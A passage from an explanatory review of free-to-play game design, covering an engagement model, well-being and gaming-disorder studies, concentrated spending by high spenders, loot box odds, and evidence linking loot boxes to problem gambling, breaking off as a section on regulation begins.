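The earlier example varied how gripping the content was while keeping its value fixed. In games the two often rise together, since a surprise reward can be both more gripping and more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues have a version of the model for this. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that q = 0.9, each item takes time worth 1, and an item that the thoughtful self wants is worth 1.5 + 0.4p. She then wants ten items per visit on average, and her net gain is

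10 × (0.5 + 0.4p) − p/(1 − p).

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Player's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 0.89 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she would lose 0.4, so she stays away) | 0 |

Up to p = 0.5, making the game more gripping increases both engagement and the player's gain. Beyond that, she plays more but gains less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, the design that maximises engagement always leaves the player with a gain of exactly zero, so the company's engagement figures are highest when she is on the verge of deleting the game.

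This is harder to avoid because real players differ. A feature that gives most players p = 0.5 could give a few 0.85, and the company could not tell from the average session length. It also might not lose players soon enough to notice the problem, because a player who gains much less than she could have may still have reason to come back.

The model also helps explain energy timers. A forced break gives the thoughtful self a chance to leave, which is most valuable when the game is very hard to stop playing. An offer to refill the player's lives for a small payment lets the impulsive self skip the break.

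### Studies of players' well-being

In the model, longer play can make people worse off. To find out whether it actually does, researchers have to ask players about their well-being. Older studies mostly relied on players' own estimates of how long they played, which are often badly wrong, but newer ones use playing times logged by game companies.

*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) used six weeks of play logs from seven publishers for 38,935 adults. The logs covered one game per player, such as Animal Crossing or Gran Turismo Sport. The players also answered three surveys, two weeks apart. The analysis compared each player with themselves over time, so that lasting differences between people would not distort the result, and tested whether playing more in one fortnight predicted feeling better or worse in the next.

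Players' well-being barely changed with the time they spent playing. An extra hour of play a day was associated with a rise of 0.03 points in mood on a 13-point scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points in life satisfaction on an 11-point scale (−0.15 to 0.09). Vuorre and colleagues estimate that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice a difference in mood.

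Why people played seemed to matter more. When players felt more than usual that they were playing because they wanted to, they were later more satisfied with life, by 0.18 points for each point on a seven-point scale (0.08 to 0.32). Feeling pressured to play predicted lower life satisfaction, by 0.11 points, and slightly worse mood. We would expect this if compulsion loops hurt people by making play feel compulsory, but the evidence for harm is weak because both intervals for pressure include zero.

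The sample may also have missed the people most at risk. At most 3% of those invited took part, and players who dropped out were less satisfied with life and felt more pressure to play. Even in a perfectly representative sample, a minority can be harmed without much change in the average. If 5% of players lost one point of well-being and everyone else gained 0.05 points, the average would barely change.

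A stronger design comes from Japan, where shops ran lotteries to decide who could buy scarce consoles during the pandemic. In *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97,602 people aged 10 to 69 and compared lottery winners with losers, using 8,192 responses from people who had entered. Because the winners were chosen by chance, the two groups should have been similar except in how often they had entered.

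Winners of lotteries for a Nintendo Switch or PlayStation 5 played about half an hour more per day. Winning reduced psychological distress by about 0.2 standard deviations for the Switch and about 0.1 for the PlayStation. PlayStation winners were also about 0.2 standard deviations more satisfied with life. Some winners didn't buy a console and some losers got one elsewhere, so the estimated effects of owning one are larger, at 0.6 standard deviations less distress for the Switch and 0.12 for the PlayStation. The benefit of extra play shrank above three hours a day.

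This is good evidence that games can make people happier. Simple correlations in the same survey had linked some measures of gaming to more distress, which shows how misleading such correlations can be. But people stuck at home had unusually good reasons to want a console and few other things to do. The extra play was also on consoles, and Egami and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to smartphone games.

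Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* with logs from 703 American adults who played on the Switch. Hours played in the previous two weeks did not predict life satisfaction, mood, depressive symptoms or general well-being. The results were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect, partly because these were light players. Just over half had played no Nintendo-published games in those two weeks, and the logs didn't cover other publishers' games.

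Players who thought that gaming supported their work, social life and daily routines did report better well-being than those who thought it interfered. This could mean that how well games fit into someone's life matters more than how many hours they play, or that unhappy people view their hobbies more negatively. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The same group has since assembled better data. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, describes logs from about 2,000 people on Switch, Steam and Xbox, paired with 12 weeks of surveys, including 30 daily ones.

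None of these studies tested compulsion loops. They compared people who played more with people who played less, or people with and without a console, mostly using games that people buy. To find out whether streaks or timers harm players, a company would have to run an A/B test of the feature and, some months later, ask both groups how they were doing.

### Gaming disorder

Some players do lose control. In 2019 the World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder in the ICD-11, its international classification of diseases. To be diagnosed, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities, and continue despite negative consequences. Long hours alone don't qualify, because the pattern must also normally last 12 months and cause significant distress or impairment.

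The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, still lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The proposed diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, including preoccupation, deceiving others about one's gaming, and playing to escape a bad mood. Critics object that many healthy enthusiasts think about games a lot and play them to cheer themselves up.

Estimates of how common internet gaming disorder is vary widely. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine meta-analyses and found a median of 6.2%. In the three that compared the sexes, the median was about 10% for males and 4% for females. In the three that compared gamers with the general population, it was 8.2% for gamers and 3.1% for the general population. Most of the underlying studies used questionnaires, which identify probable cases, not diagnosed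 patients.

*Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (de Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,620 young men at a Swiss army recruitment centre. Nearly all young Swiss men have to attend, and 96% of those eligible took part, so the study avoids the usual problem of volunteers differing from everyone else. By the DSM-5 criteria 3.8% had gaming disorder, and by the ICD-11 criteria 2.5% did. Of the 128 men who met at least one definition, only 30 met both.

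That result makes it hard to give a single figure, and Musetti and colleagues describe further reasons for doubt. In one study, 60% of people with the diagnosis had a different one a year later. Another study, of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, concluded that problem gaming is better understood as a consequence of conditions such as depression and attention deficit disorder. On that view, many heavy players are using games to cope, and taking the game away would not solve the original problem.

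The games industry opposed the WHO's decision, and its American trade body went much too far in saying that research proves games "are not addictive". Researchers mainly disagree about how to define the problem, how many people have it and what causes it. Few deny that some people's gaming seriously damages their lives. Even if only 2.5% of a game's million players were affected, that would be 25,000 people. But the criteria for the diagnosis are strict, and people can play more than they want without meeting them. A player who regularly stays up an hour later than she meant to shouldn't be diagnosed with a disorder for that alone.

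### Does playing show that people value it?

An economist might argue that someone who plays a game every night for a year values it more than whatever else she could have done, since she has had 365 chances to stop. On this view, her choices are better evidence of her preferences than her complaints the next morning. People may claim to regret playing because others look down on games, much as they claim to wish they read more poetry. The argument also has the merit of leaving adults to run their own lives.

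A player's choices are evidence about what she values, and most players seem to suffer no measurable harm. But people can repeatedly choose things they don't value. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose of the drug too low to feel or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Phone games differ from cocaine, but the experiment shows that repeated choice isn't conclusive evidence that someone values what she chooses.

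For everyday products, the better evidence comes from people who restrict themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave American smartphone users an app for limiting their own future use of social media, YouTube and web browsers. Setting a limit was optional, but use fell by about 16% on average. Kleinberg and colleagues point to experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. If those people had been choosing what was best for them, giving it up should have made them worse off.

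Setting a limit is also a choice, so it counts as evidence of what a player prefers. If a woman decides at nine in the morning to stop playing at eleven that night, then carries on past eleven, her behaviour reveals two conflicting preferences, and someone has to decide which counts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the more considered preference does. That is usually reasonable, but people can also make overly strict plans out of guilt, and a player who breaks her own rule to finish a match with friends may be right to do so.

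This evidence is about social media, and games could be different. A game company could test this by offering a random half of its players a setting that closes the game at a time they chose the day before. If few players switched it on, or most soon switched it off, that would support the view that they play about as much as they want. If many kept using it, played less and were still glad of it months later, the company would know that some of its engagement had come from people who wanted to stop.

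## Who pays for free games, and can they afford it?

Most people who play a free game for longer than they intended never pay for it. Much of the revenue often comes from a small group of those who do, whom the industry calls whales, a term borrowed from casinos. If these high spenders are rich people enjoying a hobby, they are simply paying for everyone else's entertainment, but if they can't control their spending, the business depends partly on harming them.

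### How concentrated the spending is

The best data are in *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), which analysed $4.7 billion of purchases by 69 million people in 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. It sorted the games into four types by how evenly spending was spread among paying players. The types are named after the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20% of customers provide 80% of sales. *Mobile Game Monetization*, a web summary of the research, gives the average spending of the top 1% in each type.

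| Type of game | How spending is spread | Average spent by the top 1% of payers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | Nearly equal | $19 |
| Sub-Pareto | More even than 80/20 | $138 |
| Quasi-Pareto | Top 20% provide nearly 80% | $660 |
| Hyper-Pareto | Top 1% provide about 38% | $1,700 |

In a hyper-Pareto game, someone in the top 1% of payers spends about 60 times as much as the average for the rest. Just under 12% of the games were hyper-Pareto. Nearly half the players bought things in uniform or sub-Pareto games, but those games accounted for less than 10% of the spending. Many games therefore don't depend on a few very heavy spenders, but most of the money is spent in games where spending is fairly concentrated.

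In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each, or about $3,200 a month. Social casinos, which simulate gambling without paying out cash, relied most on their biggest spenders. But at least one strategy game and one role-playing game had players who spent over $40,000.

An older study, *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (2017), found a similar pattern in purchases across all kinds of iPhone apps. Over 15 months, most buyers spent $20 or less, while 2.4% spent more than $1,000. The big spenders bought in bursts.

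An invented game with 10,000 players shows what such concentration means for a company. In this game, 9,500 players pay nothing, 400 pay $5, 90 pay $50 and 10 pay $2,000. Revenue is $26,500, and the ten biggest spenders provide about 75% of it. These numbers are realistic. The top 1% of payers, which is five people, provide 38% of revenue, as in a typical hyper-Pareto game. The top 1.5% of all players, which is 150 people, provide 93%, close to the 90% that *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) reports for a real puzzle game with 2.5 million players.

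### How companies find and court high spenders

The company makes more money if it can find the ten big spenders early. A new player of the invented game is worth $2.65 on average, and $2 of that comes from the chance that she will be one of the ten. If the company advertised to an audience with five times the share of big spenders, each new player would be worth about $10.65, and the company could afford to pay four times as much to attract her.

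This is one reason companies forecast lifetime value. *Collaborative-Enhanced Prediction of Spending on Newly Downloaded Mobile Games under Consumption Uncertainty* (2024) describes a model that predicts what someone will spend on a game they have just downloaded. The data include each person's total spending over the previous 180 days, so a heavy spender may stand out before buying anything in the new game. Prediction is difficult because the data contain 29 million zeros and a few very large totals, and some of the zeros belong to people who would have paid later.

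Companies also encourage people to spend more at once. Close and Lloyd describe interviews with 28 regular buyers of loot boxes, one of whom recalled getting 20% extra for spending £80 in one go instead of £20. Another said that with a stored card, "I could spend £500 in five seconds." Players' recollections are decent evidence that such offers exist, but not of how much they raise spending.

Companies could go further and charge each player a different price. Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026) note in *Heavy spenders in digital games* that industry patents describe basing prices on a player's past spending, but that it is hard to verify whether anyone does this.

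Setting a personal price for each player may add little profit. In *Price Discrimination and Big Data*, Pape, Helmers and colleagues (2021) used price experiments and records of about 300,000 players to model demand for gates costing about $1 in a phone puzzle game. They calculated that the best single price would have raised profit by 340%, while charging every player the most they were willing to pay would have raised it by 347%, or only about 2% more profit. But the data come from 2013, when the game was three months old. A player also needs only one key per gate, so the result is weak evidence about offers to someone who might buy hundreds of loot boxes.

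Some companies, particularly makers of casino-style games, also assign VIP managers to their biggest spenders. Like hosts at a real casino, these employees write to players personally and give them bonuses. Outsiders know about them largely from lawsuits, press interviews and companies' own descriptions of their VIP programmes. Players who sue have an interest in describing the contact as manipulation, while companies would rather call it good service. We can't tell from these sources how much the same players would have spent if nobody had contacted them.

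### Are high spenders simply wealthy?

Close and Lloyd say the industry has suggested that big spenders are just high earners who can afford it. Close, Spicer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Secondary analysis of loot box data* by combining six surveys covering 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5% of spenders, who spent more than $100 a month, provided half the revenue. People who earned more did not spend noticeably more (the correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Spending correlated more strongly with problem-gambling scores (0.34), and almost a third of the top 5% scored as problem gamblers.

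The correlation with earnings mostly describes ordinary buyers, who typically spend less than $20 a month. The few biggest spenders could still be richer than everyone else. Meschik and colleagues compared heavy and light spenders in a survey of Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19. Of the 818 who had spent money in games in the past year, the top tenth spent between €400 and €12,000 each and provided 61% of the total. Their families were no better off than those of the other payers, scoring 9.6 against 9.7 on a 13-point affluence scale. The heavy spenders averaged about €1,000 over the year, while half the pupils had €50 a month or less to spend on everything.

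About 14% of the heavy spenders probably had gaming disorder, compared with 4% of the others. The difference is large, but 73 of the 85 heavy spenders didn't have the disorder. We can't tell from the survey whether losing control of gaming led to the spending or the other way round.

Other surveys have found that income matters. Garrett, Sauer and colleagues reanalysed data from 1,049 people in three countries and found that those in higher income brackets spent more on loot boxes, although symptoms of problem gambling mattered more. PsyPost's *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* reports on research in which loot box buyers were more likely than other players to have a degree, a full-time job and an upper-middle-class income. Over half of these buyers met the criteria for moderate-risk or problem gambling, so some are evidently both well off and vulnerable.

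Whether someone can afford to spend $100 depends on what they have left after rent and food. In *Loot box engagement*, Close, Spicer and colleagues (2022) found that lower earners spend a larger share of their earnings on loot boxes. We would expect this if spending hardly rises with income, since $50 a month is 5% of a $1,000 monthly income and 1% of a $5,000 one.

In *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked at spending as a share of disposable income. In one international survey, about 1.4% of participants said they spent at least half their disposable income on loot boxes, and about 0.3% said they spent all of it or more. Someone who spent all of it was about twice as likely to be extremely distressed as someone who spent none. When Drummond and colleagues accounted for gambling problems, the estimate fell to 1.7 times and was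 no longer statistically significant. They found no link in a second data set, from China, which used a shorter measure of distress. Some of the most extreme shares may come from people who misreported their income.

This evidence contradicts the claim that high spenders are simply wealthy, but it would also be wrong to assume that most of them have a disorder or are ruining themselves. Surveys can't establish how many fit either description, because people misremember what they spent and the biggest spenders are so rare that any sample will include few of them.

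Purchase records avoid both problems, but the ones Zendle and colleagues used do not show what the players could afford. For *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm*, Zendle and Newall (2024) asked people to share their bank records and answer a questionnaire on problem gambling. The same method could show which players spend more on games than they can afford.

### What high spenders are buying

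Detailed records of play can at least help explain why people buy. In the puzzle game that Amano and Simonov studied, loot boxes bring in 96% of in-game revenue and contain characters that help players pass levels. A player might buy a box because she wants to get further or because she enjoys opening it.

Chance helps to separate these motives, since similar players who open the same kind of box get different characters. Ordinary players play much more after they draw a rare character that will help them, which suggests they wanted to make progress. The biggest spenders barely change how much they play when they draw one, once they have a fairly strong collection.

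Amano and Simonov then fitted a model in which a player repeatedly chooses whether to play a level, open a loot box or leave for good. They estimate that almost 90% of the value ordinary players get from loot boxes comes from help with the game, while for the biggest spenders 97% comes from the thrill of opening them. The biggest spenders get about 90 times as much value from loot boxes as ordinary players do, but only 2.7 times as much from playing the game. This weakens the case of companies that describe high spenders as people who especially love the game.

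The model estimates what people value from their choices, so it counts a compulsive purchase as an enjoyable one. Ibnat (2024), of the US Federal Trade Commission, raises this problem in *In-Game Lotteries Discussion*. The apparent value may reflect a mix of tastes that deserve respect and poor self-control.

### What average revenue hides

Suppose the company behind the invented game tests two changes. A limited-time loot box makes the ten biggest spenders spend 10% more, which adds $2,000 and raises average revenue per player from $2.65 to $2.85. A set of better levels makes everyone else spend 5% more, which adds $325 and raises the average to $2.68. If the company chooses by average revenue, it will pick the loot box, whatever most players think of it. Even if the loot box drove away all 400 of the people who pay $5, the company would break even.

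The company also wouldn't notice if the loot box harmed some of the ten. Suppose three of them are already in debt and each spends another $200. The company records a gain of $600. If it surveyed 500 players at random, it would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. If it surveyed all 10,000 and the loot box had made all ten go from satisfied to miserable, the share of satisfied players would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. An average can hide harm to a few users of any product, including a chatbot that serves most of its users well.

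The usual ways of making such a test more reliable can make this worse. With 10,000 players in each group, chance would typically give one group three or four more of the biggest spenders than the other, a difference of at least $6,000. That would hide the $2,000 gain, and the company would need well over a million players in each group to detect the gain reliably. Analysts can get a steadier result from fewer players by capping or discarding the largest purchases, but the result then depends even less on the people most likely to be spending too much.

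Companies have some reason to care about players who pay little or nothing. Amano and Simonov simulated a harder version of their puzzle game and found that it would earn more from the biggest spenders but lose many of the other players. They estimate that the existing design balances earning from big spenders and keeping other players well. A company that tracks how many people play, as well as average revenue, would therefore reject some changes that most players dislike. But this does little for the biggest spenders, who might keep playing and paying either way.

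To find out whether the loot box hurt any of the ten, the company would have to follow them up separately. That would be easy, because it knows which accounts are theirs and, if it employs VIP managers, is already in touch with them.

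## Do loot boxes lead to gambling problems?

In the surveys that Close, Spicer and colleagues combined, almost a third of the biggest loot box spenders scored as problem gamblers. Buying loot boxes may have drawn some of these people into gambling. Others may have gambled already and liked loot boxes for similar reasons. Researchers have been trying to tell these possibilities apart since 2018, mostly with surveys.

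### The forms a loot box takes

A loot box is any in-game purchase with random contents. *Loot boxes, problem gambling, and problem video gaming* (Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues, 2022) lists crates, cases, card packs, shards and eggs as examples. Some games sell the box itself, sometimes for an in-game currency that players buy with real money. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, players collect cases and pay for the keys that open them. In Pokémon Go, players collect eggs and can buy incubators to hatch them. Many games also give away free boxes, often to encourage people to buy more.

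The prize may be decorative, such as a costume or a weapon finish (a "skin"), or it may help the player win. Some games let players sell what they win. Steam, the PC game store owned by Counter-Strike's maker, Valve, has a marketplace for this. The marketplace listed more than six billion items in 2018 and takes 5% of each sale, according to Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*.

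Few games have loot boxes, but many of the most-played ones do. *Better than industry self-regulation* cites Europe's age-rating body, which finds them in only 2–3% of console and PC games, and an academic estimate of 36% for the most-played PC games. Wardle and Zendle (2021), in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, cite a finding that more than 70% of desktop play sessions on Steam are in games that sell them. In the studies that Montiel, Basterra-González and colleagues (2022) reviewed, between 20% and 34% of adolescent players had bought a loot box in the past year.

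### What a rare item costs

Valve charges $2.49 for a key to open a case. Suppose each case has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. On average she will need 100 openings, which cost $249. But the number varies widely, and the chance that she still doesn't have the item after n openings is 0.99^n.

| Cases opened | Cost | Chance of still not having the item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $24.90 | 90% |
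| 69 | $171.81 | 50% |
| 100 | $249.00 | 37% |
| 200 | $498.00 | 13% |
| 299 | $744.51 | 5% |

So 37% of players who spend the average amount still don't have the item, and a player who wants a 95% chance of getting it has to budget for 299 openings, or about $745. Even if all players had the same income, wanted the item equally and kept going until they got it, about one in 20 would spend more than $745. Some of the uneven spending in games with loot boxes therefore comes from bad luck. Past failures don't improve the odds of the next opening, and a player who thinks a win must be due after 100 failed openings is making the same mistake as many roulette players.

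Some games guarantee the item after a set number of failures, a rule that players call "pity". If the hundredth case always contains the item, nobody pays more than $249 for it. The average number of openings falls to (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01, or about 63, and the average cost falls to $158.

The guarantee protects players from the worst luck, but it also gives them a reason to continue, because each failure now brings the prize closer. A player who has failed 80 times needs only 18 more openings on average, and may feel that stopping would waste the first 80. The company can also offset the guarantee by lowering the odds. With a 0.6% chance and a guarantee at the 150th case, players would open 99 cases on average, almost as many as with a 1% chance and no guarantee. About 41% of them would have to open all 150 cases, which would cost $373.50.

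### Is it gambling?

Many countries legally define gambling as paying for a chance to win a prize of value. A loot box involves payment and chance, so the argument is mostly about whether its contents count as such a prize. Some game executives say that a loot box is more like a pack of baseball cards or a Kinder Egg (a chocolate egg with a toy inside) because it always contains something.

Garea and colleagues reply that loot box prizes can be extremely valuable, and that more than 90% of people who resell their prizes get back less than the box cost. The resale figure is weak evidence that loot boxes differ from baseball cards, since most packs of cards would probably resell at a loss too. Their better argument comes from the one study they cite, in which gambling problems were correlated with spending on loot boxes but not with spending on collectable card games.

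Opening a loot box is similar to gambling. The prizes come on a variable-ratio schedule, as they do from a slot machine, and many boxes open with lights, sounds and near misses. The Centre for Gambling Research at UBC surveyed two groups of adult players, and 68% of one group and 86% of the other thought of loot boxes as a form of gambling. But few people worry about some forms of gambling, such as church raffles, so researchers have to study the people who buy loot boxes to find out whether the boxes harm anyone.

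### The link with problem gambling

Most of this research uses the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. It covers things like chasing losses, borrowing money to bet and feeling guilty about gambling.

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reported the first survey of loot box buying and gambling problems, with 7,422 players. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Severity accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending, compared with 0.4% for other in-game purchases. The players had chosen to take part in a study they knew was about loot boxes, which could have distorted the result. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) therefore surveyed another 1,172 players who didn't know what the study was about, and found almost the same relationship.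 *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found a stronger link, with severity accounting for 12% of the variation.

Two teams then combined the available studies. Garea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 across 15 studies with 16,229 participants (95% interval 0.15 to 0.38). Spicer and colleagues found an average of 0.27, and 12 of their 13 publications reported a positive relationship. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because both teams searched in early 2020 and found many of the same studies. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the strength of the link probably depends on which players researchers ask and how they measure spending.

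A correlation of 0.26 means that loot box spending accounts for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in gambling scores. If both followed a bell curve, 58% of people with above-median spending would have above-median gambling scores, compared with 42% of everyone else. Among the top 5% of spenders, about 13% would also be in the top 5% for gambling problems. Many people have no gambling problems at all, so real scores are much more lopsided and these figures are only a rough guide. A link of this size is far too weak to identify individual problem gamblers from their purchases, but it is large enough to matter to a company or regulator dealing with millions of players.

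Kim and colleagues also found this link in a more recent survey, described by PsyPost, of 3,709 Canadian adults who played video games and gambled at least once a month. Over half of the loot box buyers had moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of the others. After Kim and colleagues accounted for the time and money people spent on other gambling, loot boxes were still more strongly associated with gambling problems than lotteries or sports betting were. Only electronic gambling machines had a stronger association.

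*Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (Siste et al., 2025), a review in *JMIR Serious Games*, mentions several studies that didn't find a link, including one of Chinese-speaking players.

### Three ways to explain it

Loot boxes might lead people to gamble. A player could learn to enjoy staking money on chance, or get so used to small losses that a betting app seems familiar. Some players say something like this happened to them. Fullwood, Spicer and colleagues (2022), in *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, asked such players for their reasons, and the most common were that they sought excitement, that loot boxes had made gambling seem normal, and that both activities were addictive. But people can be wrong about why they started gambling. *Contentious Issues and Future Directions in Adolescent Gambling Research* notes that in studies of games that simulate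 gambling, only a minority of young people report having moved on to real gambling.

It is also possible that gamblers are drawn to loot boxes because they already know and like the feeling of waiting for a result. In that case, loot boxes wouldn't have created the gambling problem, but they would give it another outlet.

Something else, such as impulsiveness or a taste for risk, might instead cause both loot box use and gambling problems. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* reports a survey of 1,495 loot box buyers and 1,223 players who bought other things in games. Riskier loot box use was associated with gambling problems, impulsiveness, and the mistaken beliefs about chance that are common among gamblers. If shared traits explained the whole link, removing loot boxes would not change people's gambling.

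All three could be true at once. An impulsive teenager might buy loot boxes, start betting because of them, and then buy more loot boxes because of the betting.

A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations, and Kim and colleagues' survey has the further problem that everyone in it already gambled. Researchers need to find people who don't gamble, record what they buy in games, and check later who has started gambling.

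### Following players over time

Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future*, followed players aged 18 to 26, of whom 415 did not gamble at the start. Six months later, about 11% of these non-gamblers had started. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start, and spent more on gambling afterwards. Spending on items with known contents predicted neither outcome, so a general habit of spending money in games doesn't explain the result. Brooks and Clark also found some evidence for the opposite direction. Among people who didn't use loot boxes at first, those with more mistaken beliefs about gambling later spent more on loot boxes.

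In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) repeated the study in British Columbia but had trouble finding enough people. They recruited mainly through the discussion site Reddit and discarded 60% of the responses, many of them probably from bots. That left 83 non-gamblers. Of these, 54 answered the second survey, and seven had started gambling. With so few people, the link between loot box spending and starting to gamble was not statistically significant, although loot box spending did predict how much people later spent on gambling.

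Palmer and colleagues then used a Bayesian analysis to update the first study's results with the new data, and it supported the link. Each doubling of loot box spending went with 27% higher odds of starting to gamble, so someone who had spent $160 would have about 2.6 times the odds of someone who had spent $10. But because the analysis started from the first study's results, it is only partly an independent check on them. Also, 35 of the 83 "non-gamblers" had gambled before, so some of those who "started" may have been going back to it.

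The question matters more for teenagers, who can often buy loot boxes years before they can legally bet. Palmer and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which adolescents who used loot boxes did more online gambling six months later and had more symptoms of problem gambling. Grosemans and colleagues followed 561 Belgians aged 10 to 17 for a year, as their publisher describes in *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements more likely to start* (2025). Those who had used loot boxes, prize wheels or casino-style games, or watched gambling videos, were more likely to gamble a year later, but those who had gambled were no more likely to take up these activities.

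The Belgian effects were modest. More than 2,000 people answered each survey, but only 561 answered both. Anyone who had done a listed activity once in the past year counted as having gambled, so a teenager could be counted without having a gambling problem. Scratch cards were the most popular form of gambling, and about 37% of the teenagers had used them.

Hibai González, a researcher at the University of Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the Belgian study shows that games with these features lead to real gambling. The study does show which tended to come first, but the legal age for gambling could produce that order by itself. A 14-year-old with a taste for risk can buy loot boxes today but may have to wait four years to open a betting account. She would then appear in the data as someone who moved from loot boxes to gambling, even if the loot boxes had no effect on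 her.

The best evidence against loot boxes leading to gambling problems comes from *The relationship between problematic gambling severity and engagement with gambling products* (Wardle and Tipping, 2023), a study of 2,080 young people in Britain. Wardle and Tipping tested whether people who had bought loot boxes in the past year had worse gambling problems a year later, after accounting for their earlier gambling scores and other gambling. Buyers' later scores were an estimated 8% higher, with a 95% interval from 38% lower to 87% higher. That range is compatible with no effect or quite a large one, and Wardle and Tipping warn that the study was too small to rule out a link. The second survey also took place in 2020, after lockdowns had closed betting shops and cancelled live sport, so it was an unusual year to look for new gamblers.

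They also say that loot boxes may sometimes get the blame for the effects of skin betting, which means staking game items on outside websites or against other players. In a first analysis of 497 people who gambled in both years, loot box buyers had higher gambling scores. When Wardle and Tipping simplified their model, loot boxes dropped out but skin betting remained, and people who bet skins had scores 2.3 times as high as those who didn't. Most other studies haven't measured skin betting, so we can't tell whether it accounts for some of their results.

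Only 12 of the 289 publications in the Siste review followed people over time. All five that looked for a gateway among adolescents found one, as did two of the four that looked among adults. That difference would make sense if teenagers are easier to influence, but the nine studies covered different things, including gambling advertisements, virtual currencies and problematic gaming, so they don't all test the effect of loot boxes. Siste and colleagues also cite work in which players' beliefs about gambling explained the move from gaming to gambling better than loot boxes did.

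Any effect may also fade. *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents* found that teenagers who used gambling-like features more had worse gaming problems a year later, but not two years later. The study measured gaming problems rather than gambling problems, but it is still a reason to be careful about treating a six-month result as the start of a lifelong habit.

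### Weak measurements and few experiments

Nearly all of these studies rely on what people say about themselves. In *When gaming leads to gambling*, Luke Clark, who worked on both Canadian follow-up studies, told the Centre for Brain Health that people have a lot of trouble reporting their spending accurately. Random mistakes would usually make the link look weaker than it is, but it would look stronger if some people exaggerate all their bad habits and others play them all down.

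Questionnaires about loot boxes and gambling can also overlap. The Risky Loot Box Index, which several studies use, includes a question about whether people have bought more loot boxes after failing to get valuable items. This is very close to asking whether they chase losses, a standard sign of problem gambling. Scores on the index have a correlation of about 0.5 with gambling severity, roughly twice that of loot box spending, and the overlap may explain some of the difference.

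Samples are often unusual too. The Educator's *Loot box purchases linked to gambling and video game addiction, study finds* describes an international survey in which 96% of participants had bought a loot box in the past year and 41% did so more than once a week. In the studies Montiel and colleagues reviewed, between 23% and 44% of adult players had bought one in the past year. Surveys of enthusiasts are useful for studying heavy buyers but poor for estimating how many ordinary players are at risk.

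Experiments would be the best way to test whether loot boxes cause gambling problems, but there are very few. In *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, people who had briefly played with gambling-like rewards took no more risks afterwards. This counts against the idea that loot boxes immediately make people reckless, but it is weak evidence about the effects of buying them for years. Researchers could not ethically test those effects by randomly assigning children to buy loot boxes for that long.

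The makers of the game Heroes of the Storm created something closer to a real-world trial when they removed its loot boxes. In a small follow-up study that Spicer and colleagues describe, problem gamblers then spent significantly less in the game, though the results depended on the statistical model. If that result holds up, loot boxes were bringing in money from problem gamblers that the game's other products didn't. But the study doesn't show whether the boxes had helped cause the gambling problems.

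Researchers have firmly established, at least in Western countries, that people with gambling problems tend to spend more on loot boxes. There is reasonable evidence that young people who buy them are more likely to gamble later. Nobody has yet shown that loot boxes cause the later gambling, and the evidence that they cause gambling problems is weaker still. A small effect on some teenagers seems more likely than none, given how often the adolescent studies point the same way. But a taste for risk could lead teenagers both to buy loot boxes and to gamble, which could explain much of what these studies found.

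Garea and colleagues argue that the link between loot boxes and gambling problems is a concern whatever its cause, because loot boxes either make those problems worse or take a disproportionate amount of money from vulnerable people. That is a good reason to act, but what would work still depends on the cause. If loot boxes turn teenagers into gamblers, keeping minors away from loot boxes could prevent problems years later. If they mainly attract adults who already gamble too much, an age limit would miss most of the people at risk, and a cap on spending would probably help more.

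## What happened when governments regulated game design?

Several governments acted before researchers had settled whether loot boxes cause gambling problems. Some banned loot boxes, while others made companies publish the odds, limited how long children could play, or took companies to court. Much of what we know about the results comes from Leon Xiao, a researcher who has repeatedly checked whether a country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games follow its rules.

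### Bans

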